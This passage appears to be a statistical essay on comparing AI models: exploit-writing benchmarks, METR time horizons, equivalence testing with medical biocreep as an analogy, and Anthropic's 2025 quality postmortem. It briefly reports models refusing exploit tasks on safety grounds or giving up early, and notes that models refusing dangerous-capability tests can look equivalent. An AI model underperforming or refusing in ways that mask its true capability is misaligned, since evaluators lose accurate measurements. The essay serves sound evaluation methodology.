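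The ratio is far less certain than the difference. Opus 5 produced about 50 times as many full exploits, but a count of 2 is compatible with an expected count from 0.2 to 7.2, which would put the ratio between 14 and 400.

On OSS-Fuzz, the share of targets with any success rose by 41 percentage points. The z-score is about 19 if the targets are independent, and about 10 if there are effectively only 228 of them, one per project.

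### A comparable jump at OpenAI

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models one two-hour attempt at each of 898 real software flaws, with standard defenses switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 of them and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, a difference with a z of 5.3 when the results are not paired by flaw. On the 193 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the count rose from 1 to 22.

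GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds, so part of the gap could reflect those refusals rather than a difference in ability. But even if it had solved all 36, z would still be 2.2.

On the same test, the scores of Anthropic's models differed slightly in one case and greatly in another. Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and the newer Opus 4.7 solved 7, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.13). Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview solved 157. According to the ExploitGym paper, it had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that all models had identical prompts. Extra instructions are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, but they make its exact size harder to interpret.

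### Two models that are both alike and different

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are indistinguishable on Anthropic's general index, and they had some success on nearly the same share of OSS-Fuzz targets (79.4% and 80%, a difference of 0.3 standard errors). But Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits, while Opus 5 produced 4.

With counts this small, the normal approximation is unreliable, but an exact calculation is easy. Between them the models produced 17 complete exploits. If they were equally good, each exploit would be equally likely to have come from either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4, in either direction, is

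2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380)/2¹⁷ = 0.049

where the numbers in parentheses count the ways of assigning 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 17 exploits to one model.

This p-value is barely below 0.05, and it is valid only if the exploits are independent. The 830 targets come from only 228 projects, so a single weakness in shared code could produce several exploits. If the exploits came in pairs from the same project, the effective split would be about 7 to 2, and p would rise to 0.18. But if Mythos 5 succeeded on all four of the targets that Opus 5 did, the comparison would depend only on the nine where Mythos 5 alone succeeded, and p would fall to 0.004. Anthropic doesn't publish the results by target, so outsiders can't tell which correction matters more.

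Anthropic's July card also compares the two models on about ten measures of cyber ability, including three from ExploitBench and two from OSS-Fuzz, so one of them could appear significant by chance. With ten independent measures and no true difference on any of them, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. The p-value of 0.049 is well above that. (The correction is too strict when the measures are related, as these are.) The z of 10 on CyberGym would remain significant even after correcting for a thousand tests, which would raise the threshold for z only from 1.96 to 4.1.

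Other tests support Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 is better at developing exploits. It led by 132 to 99 on ExploitBench, and in a test on the Firefox browser it produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The Firefox result may be weak evidence of skill with other flaws, because almost every success used the same two flaws when Anthropic ran that test on Mythos Preview. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the two models about equally capable of attacking simulated company networks. Mythos 5 is probably better at writing exploits, but that conclusion depends on the agreement among several tests, since the split of 13 to 4 would not be enough by itself.

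### Why complete success can rise so suddenly

An exploit requires a series of steps, and failing at any one of them can ruin it. Suppose a task has ten stages, and a model has the same independent chance p of passing each. It completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
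| 90% | 34.9% |

A test that requires every stage to succeed makes early progress hard to see and exaggerates later progress. In every row, the success rate per stage rises by 10 points, but the overall score rises by half a point in the second row and by 24 points in the last. On 100 tasks, a test of one stage in the last row would compare 80% with 90% (z = 2.0), while a test of the whole task would compare 10.7% with 34.9% (z = 4.2). For a model that improves from 50% to 60% per stage, the test of the whole task would probably show zero successes both times.

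*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. It also finds that real models don't have constant accuracy and can correct their own mistakes, so the table is only a rough guide.

Results from ExploitBench show how this works in practice. Lee and Brumley counted the flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs:

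| Tier reached | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 24 | 37 |
| Gaining some control inside V8's sandbox | 12 | 35 |
| Gaining control outside the sandbox | 0 | 21 |
| Running the attacker's code | 0 | 18 |

The sandbox is a barrier that confines the damage a flaw can do. The models tie at the lowest tier and are 18 flaws apart at the highest. Unlike in the invented example, the gains were uneven across the stages. Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 60% of the flaws where it had gained control inside it, and Opus 4.7 never did. Cheng and colleagues call this step a "capability cliff". If Opus 4.7 had passed the last two stages as often as Mythos Preview, it would have produced about six full exploits instead of none. Differences at the earlier stages account for the rest of the gap to Mythos Preview's 18.

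Scores on many of these tests also started near zero, which makes improvement easier to detect. If the old model never succeeds and both models get the same number of attempts, six independent successes by the new model are enough for a statistically significant difference (p = 2/2⁶, or 0.03), whether the test has 50 tasks or 5,000.

A first success can still be weak evidence of improvement if earlier models made few attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had done so. The p-value would be 0.21 if the comparison were with one earlier model that failed ten times, and 0.01 if it were with 30 failures by equally capable earlier models.

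### Could the choice of metric explain the jumps?

There is an older argument about whether sudden improvements in language models are real. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the idea in a formula. Let Z be a model's underlying score on a task, which improves smoothly, and let τ be the score needed to pass. The benchmark reports only

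A = P(Z > τ)

and A can rise steeply as typical values of Z approach τ, even though nothing sudden has happened to Z.

Later work suggests that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests using a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once the models became good enough at predicting text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also concludes that metric choice can't account for every case. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some discontinuities could be genuine.

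That debate is mostly about whether abilities grow smoothly with the size of a model or the amount of training. Even on a smooth curve, two releases can be far apart if there was a lot of progress between them. A pass mark can exaggerate the difference between two models, but it can't create one if they are equally good at every stage.

The metric argument does apply to the size of the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Full exploits on ExploitBench rose about 50-fold, while the average number of flags rose only 1.8-fold. But the step still stands out when measured in flags. Going down the table of Claude models, the gains are 1.4, 4.6, 0.7 and 1.8 flags, and the 4.6 is the step to Opus 5. (Flags aren't a perfect scale either, since some are much harder to earn than others.)

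The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the gap between two models from their scores. If Z is normally distributed across tasks with the same spread for every model, the CyberGym scores imply that Opus 4.6 was about 0.05 standard deviations better than Sonnet 4.6, and Mythos Preview about 0.5 better than Opus 4.6. Even after removing the effect of the pass mark, the second gap is roughly nine times as large as the first.

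Counting flags is more useful for anticipating progress, because the count can rise before any exploit works. Counting full exploits measures the danger more directly, since an attacker who completes four stages out of five may have nothing usable.

The limits set on a test can also change the size of the gap between models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the difference between two of the company's models on ExploitBench shrank when the limit rose from 300 turns to 600. A test on which scores start near zero may not stay useful for long. OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, according to the security vendor Penligent.

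## METR's time horizons

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Unlike a percentage score on a test, a time horizon has no upper limit. The model itself is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Forecasters rely heavily on METR's chart of time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

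### How task results become hours

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. The suite that replaced it in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) describe the method, which has four steps:

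1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no usable times, an expert's value stands in. That is the case for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two statisticians.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
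3. A computer fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the logarithm of the task length rises.
4. To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons is the interval.

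The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, p is 50%. The fit gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose an invented model makes ten attempts at each of four lengths of task:

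| Task length | Observed success | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 37% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 12% |

The values that make these results most probable are β = 1.03 and h = 2.3 hours. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, though no task in the example has that exact length. Every result affects the horizon, including those on much longer tasks. Two more successes on the 16-hour tasks would raise the horizon to 3.4 hours. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of 36 minutes, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five.

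METR draws with replacement, so each resample is as large as the original sample. Its intervals therefore avoid the flaw that makes the intervals for Anthropic's index too narrow.

### What overlapping intervals can't show

METR published these horizons for six Claude models on the original suite. The last column gives the z-score for the difference between each model and the one above it, calculated from the published intervals on a logarithmic scale as if the errors were independent.

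| Model | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Overlap with the model above | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 56 | 28 to 94 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 75 | 38 to 132 | 38 to 94 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 | 44 to 144 | 44 to 132 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 114 | 56 to 215 | 56 to 144 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 122 | 59 to 252 | 59 to 215 | 0.1 |
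| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 110 to 252 | 1.2 |

Every model's interval overlaps its neighbour's. Of the 15 possible pairs, only Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 have separate intervals.

The other 14 pairs have overlapping intervals, but they may still differ in capability, and the differences may even be statistically significant. Two 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). A test of the difference, with independent errors, requires a gap of only 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. If the two standard errors are equal, requiring separate intervals means requiring a z of 2.77 instead of 1.96, which chance would produce 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference.

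On the January 2026 suite, METR (2026) gives Opus 4 a horizon of 101 minutes (interval 58 to 170) and Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). The intervals meet at 170 minutes, but the difference between the horizons is statistically significant (z = 2.5, p = 0.01).

Even that calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both models took the same tasks. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so each interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Much of that uncertainty cancels out when the models are compared. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that the error bars for comparing models are "a bit smaller" for this reason. Calculating both models' horizons from the same resamples, as in the paired calculation for Anthropic's index, would show how much smaller.

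METR has run a paired comparison of a different kind, which shows how much overlap can hide. In January it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to an open-source system called Inspect, and it ran five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria (49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (39 to 150). Those intervals overlap almost completely, and z would be only 0.4 if the errors were independent. But when METR compared the scores task by task, o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. So did GPT-4o, whose intervals also overlapped heavily. (A simple paired test ignores task families, so it may be somewhat too quick to find differences.)

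Testing both models on the same tasks doesn't cancel every error, though. In March, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cuts this by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, so the improvement may well be real. But the measured gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends a lot on whether those five tasks are in the suite.

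### The trend is clearer than its points

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. Going from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings in about 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That needn't match the reported doubling time, because the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks.

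METR's January fits show how precisely it can measure a doubling time:

| Models in the fit | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the oldest models |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

On the newer suite, the top of the interval is 1.5 times the bottom for models since 2023 and 4.3 times the bottom for Opus 4.5's horizon.

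The doubling time is more precise for the same reason that a fitted line did better than comparisons of neighbouring versions in the ten-version series. On the newer suite, horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings, and a factor-of-two error in one model's horizon is an error of only one doubling. An error that all the models share doesn't change the slope. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that even a tenfold error in the horizons would change the date at which models reach a given level by only about two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the seven months per doubling that METR then measured, and would be 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

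METR's note on limitations, by one of the original paper's main authors, makes the same distinction. The author stands by the long-run slope but has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so the standard error of one horizon is about half a doubling. By a rough calculation, if the errors are independent, two models' horizons have to differ by two doublings, or a factor of four, for a comparison to have 80% power. At the November pace, horizons take seven months to grow that much. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a gap of 0.9 doublings would be enough, which takes about three months.

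### What a longer series costs

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the length of the tasks in a suite limits how long a horizon it can measure. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. If a model passes most of them, the results barely constrain the right-hand side of the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated less than two months after METR had expanded it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

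Harder tasks take longer to calibrate. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if some people fail. METR has human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite, compared with six of the 14 longest in the original. Testing a model is also slow. METR says that about 1,000 runs should take a day, but that restarts, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually stretch an evaluation to one or two weeks.

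Old models then have to take the new test. In January METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to their scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. These are some of the changes:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | January 2026 suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
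| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the January suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon on that suite is 89 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4, or 6.5 doublings in two years. If METR had rerun only Opus 4.5 and kept the old figure for GPT-4, the ratio would have been 38, or 5.2 doublings, because the two models would have been measured on different tests.

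METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, but they should have moved much less than those intervals allow. METR explains in its discussion of the doubling time that the old intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks, 53 of which METR revised. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The change of software mattered less, since three models had nearly the same horizons in Vivaria and Inspect on the January suite.

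Errors in the analysis are easier to fix than errors in the tasks. In March METR found that its fitting program had been penalizing steep curves by mistake. Refitting the curves without the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and METR didn't have to run the models again. The figures in the table are from before the correction.

### How much depends on METR's choices

The shortage of long tasks drew criticism well before models saturated the suite. *How to game the METR plot* objected to drawing large conclusions about individual models or AI timelines from the 14 tasks in the original suite that took people between one and four hours. Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. A logistic curve can't match a drop that sudden, and METR's fitted curve put the horizon at 59 minutes. METR replies that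 it put the quality of tasks ahead of their number, that the original number was enough to establish the slope, and that the lack of longer tasks has since become a problem. It also says task selection is the main source of uncertainty in its results.

More attempts at the same tasks would add little information, because a model usually passes every attempt at a task or fails every one. Nguyen and Fithian found this in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and the fitted curves were right.

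#### The shape of the curve

For the strongest models, a few careless failures on very short tasks can raise the measured horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so the failures make the whole curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR points out that the results mostly stay within the published intervals, although that is mainly because the intervals are so wide.

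Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log task length with a flexible curve that all models share. On all 12 of their measures, their versions predicted results on unseen task families better than the best of METR's logistic fits. Difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

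In its limitations note, METR had already recommended a flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks. It said it kept the logistic curve partly because it was easy to understand and quick to fit about 300,000 times. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's plot. So METR's numbers may be a better guide to which model is more capable than to how long a task each one can do.

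#### The human times

Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about 25% to 40% with the standard curve, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

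ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which made individual intervals 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failure after several hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and argues that using a consistent convention matters most. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports METR's position.

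An error that grows with task length is a more serious possibility, because most of the longest tasks have no human times. METR answers that the tasks in its original paper span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so such an error wouldn't change the doubling time much. That is convincing for the trend since 2019, which covers many doublings, but not for a short recent stretch. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, horizons on the January suite doubled every 3.7 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half of METR's estimate because the long tasks were half as long as estimated, the doubling time over those nine months would be 6.4 months. METR concedes in its limitations note that an error like this could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which the public data can't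 settle.

#### Which models are in the fit

The choice of starting year affects the doubling time more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations. On the January suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's interval for the 131-day figure accounts for chance in which tasks were included, but not for the choice of starting year, and METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. The two suites also cover different sets of models, so some of the change from 165 days to 131 could come from the models rather than the tasks.

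*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as companies became unable to keep raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's doubling time in November still implied tenfold growth a year.

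## Showing that a new version is no different

Sometimes a developer wants to show that two versions are alike. It may have compressed a model to make it cheaper to run, or moved it to new chips, and want to assure customers that the answers are as good as before. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because the worse a test is at detecting differences, the more likely it is to find none.

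Suppose the new version is truly 3 points worse, and the two versions disagree on 10% of questions. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the standard error of the paired difference is about 3.2 points, and the test will show "no significant difference" about 84% of the time. With 2,500 questions, that happens about 0.3% of the time. A company that wants to report no change therefore has an incentive to test on fewer questions. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to analyzing non-significant results, recommends equivalence tests among other remedies.

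### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

In an equivalence test, the tester first states a margin M, the largest acceptable difference. The tester then calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the versions, and can call them equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −M and +M. A non-inferiority test checks only that the lower end is above −M, so a much better version also passes.

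An error rate of 5% requires a 90% interval, which has a 5% chance of error at each end. Only one end can lead to a false finding that the versions are within M of each other, because two versions can differ by M or more in only one direction. In the 100-question example, the 90% interval extends 5.2 points to each side of the measured difference. No result on that benchmark could show that the versions are within 1 point of each other, so the company no longer benefits from testing too little.

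The number of questions depends on the variance V of the question-by-question differences. If the true difference is zero, the measured one falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The interval adds another 1.645 standard errors on each side, so for 80% power the margin has to be 2.93 standard errors wide:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / M²

With a V of 1/9, which comes from Miller's example of two models with correlated scores, and a margin of 1 point, this gives about 9,500 questions. Other claims need very different numbers:

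| What the tester wants to show | True difference | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 points | None | 1,100 |
| Within 1 point | None | 9,500 |
| Within 0.5 points | None | 38,000 |
| No more than 1 point worse | 0.5 points better | 3,100 |
| No more than 1 point worse | None | 6,900 |
| No more than 1 point worse | 0.5 points worse | 27,500 |

As in the earlier sample-size calculation, run-to-run variance would quadruple every figure in the table if each model gave one sampled answer per question. But V can be much smaller than 1/9 for versions that rarely disagree. For right-or-wrong questions, V is roughly the share on which the two versions differ, so if they differ on 2%, about 1,700 questions are enough to show that they are equal to within 1 point.

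Statistical significance and equivalence are separate questions. A large test can show both that a new version is worse and that the difference is too small to matter, while a small test may show neither.

### How small losses add up in medicine

Medical researchers have studied what happens when such comparisons form a chain. They often test a new drug against an existing one because giving patients a placebo may be unethical when an effective treatment exists. The new drug might be cheaper or have fewer side effects, so doctors may accept it even if it works slightly less well.

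*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarizes how regulators in the US and Europe want companies to set the margin, which is the smaller of two limits. The first is based on the old drug's advantage over a placebo, and the new drug typically has to keep at least half of that advantage. The second is the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable.

A margin limits the loss only within a single trial. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe "biocreep" as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so effectiveness declines over time.

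A hypothetical drug cures 80% of patients, and a placebo cures 60%. Requiring a new drug to keep half of that advantage gives a margin of 10 points. Five new drugs follow, each with a true cure rate 4 points lower than the one before. Each trial has about 1,900 patients per group, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. The trials use the 2.5% error rate that is usual for trials of this kind.

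| New drug | True cure rate | Advantage over placebo | Chance of passing against the previous drug | Chance of passing against the original drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 16 points | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 72% | 12 points | 98% | 27% |
| 3 | 68% | 8 points | 98% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 64% | 4 points | 98% | Almost zero |
| 5 | 60% | None | 98% | Almost zero |

There is a 90% chance that all five drugs pass their trials against their predecessors, even though the fifth is no better than a placebo. Each trial's conclusion was correct, because every drug was within 10 points of the one before it. The margin stayed at 10 points because no trial had a placebo group, which would have shown that the drugs' advantage over placebo was shrinking.

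Larger trials make this kind of drift more likely, because more data makes it easier to confirm that a 4-point loss is within a 10-point margin. With a quarter as many patients, each drug would have only a 52% chance of passing, and the chance that all five pass would be about 4%. The remedy is a narrower margin or a fixed comparator. With a 3-point margin, each drug in the larger trials would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

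Drift also requires the new drugs to be worse on average. If each new drug were equally likely to be 4 points better or 4 points worse, nearly all would pass the larger trials, so the gains and losses would roughly cancel. In the smaller trials, about half of the worse drugs would fail and almost none of the better ones would, so cure rates would tend to rise.

The risk is therefore greatest when developers are aiming for something other than effectiveness, or have no clear benefit to offer. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found many comparisons of stents and artificial valves from different manufacturers in which the new device had no clear advantage in areas other than effectiveness. Many of these trials still allowed relative margins above 1.5, so a new device could pass with a rate of bad outcomes 50% higher than that of the device it was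 compared with. The review describes biocreep as a major concern when each generation is tested only against the previous one.

It is less clear whether this happens often. The observational study of margins concluded that they don't prevent treatment effects from degrading on average. But it looked at registered and published trials as a group, and a decline across separate trials is weaker evidence than following one line of drugs in which each becomes the comparator for the next.

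Researchers are more likely to wrongly accept an inferior drug when patients don't keep to their assigned treatment. If some in each group switch to the other treatment, the groups become more alike and the new drug looks closer to the old one. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, when 10% of participants switch and researchers analyze patients by the group they were assigned to, the chance of this error can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Even with a 10% chance of error each time, the chance of four such errors in a row is only one in 10,000, so a long decline is much more likely to come from losses smaller than the margin.

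*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the comparator's original trials against a placebo. A company would then have to account for how much of the effect was left. If the margin in the example were always half the comparator's true remaining advantage, it would be only 4 points by the fourth drug and 2 by the fifth, and a drug 4 points worse than its comparator would almost certainly fail.

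### Abilities that should not rise

For a dangerous ability, such as writing software exploits, the developer has to show that the new version is not much better than the old one. This reverses the direction of the test, so the upper end of the interval has to be below +M. The EU's test of similar safety, described in the next section, is a rule of this general kind.

A rolling baseline creates the same problem here as in medicine. Suppose the ten versions in the invented series, each 1 point better than the last, are answering questions about how to carry out attacks. The developer allows a margin of 3 points, and the standard error of each difference is 0.5 points. Each new version has a 99% chance of passing against its predecessor, and there is a 92% chance that all nine pass, even though the score rises by 9 points over the series. Version 3 would have a 64% chance of passing against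 version 1, and version 4 would have only a 5% chance.

An equivalence test also can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. Medical researchers call a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one its "assay sensitivity". *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial without it will probably fail to show that a new drug is better than the old one, but can easily show that it is no worse. The European regulator suggests including a placebo group where possible, so that researchers can check that the old drug beat the placebo.

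Two versions that both fail every ten-stage attack, or both refuse to try, will look equivalent even if one is better at each stage. The AI counterpart of a placebo group would be a third model already known to be weaker or stronger. If the test can't distinguish that model from the other two, its failure to find a difference between them is very weak evidence that they are alike.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

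Between August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't show it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that deliver the models to users. These systems run on three types of chip, and Anthropic's standard is that answers should be equally good on all three types.

The first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages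 tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

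At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each token. Engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. This could depend on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

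Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change the final score. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

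Even with a good benchmark, the misrouting would have been hard to detect because it affected such a small share of requests. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose they were wrong 20 percentage points more often. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average score would fall by only 0.16 points. Detecting that drop with 80% power, at a paired variance of 1/9, would take about 340,000 questions. At the 16% peak, the score would fall by 3.2 points and about 850 questions would be enough, but the tester would have had to run them on the live service within that hour. A user whose whole conversation went to the wrong server would have noticed a much larger change than the average drop.

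The diagnosis was gradual too. On September 9, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two issues as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of finding the most probable tokens. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and decided to run quality checks continuously on the systems that customers use. The continuous checks matter because a benchmark run on a correctly configured server can't detect requests going to the wrong server, however many questions the benchmark has.

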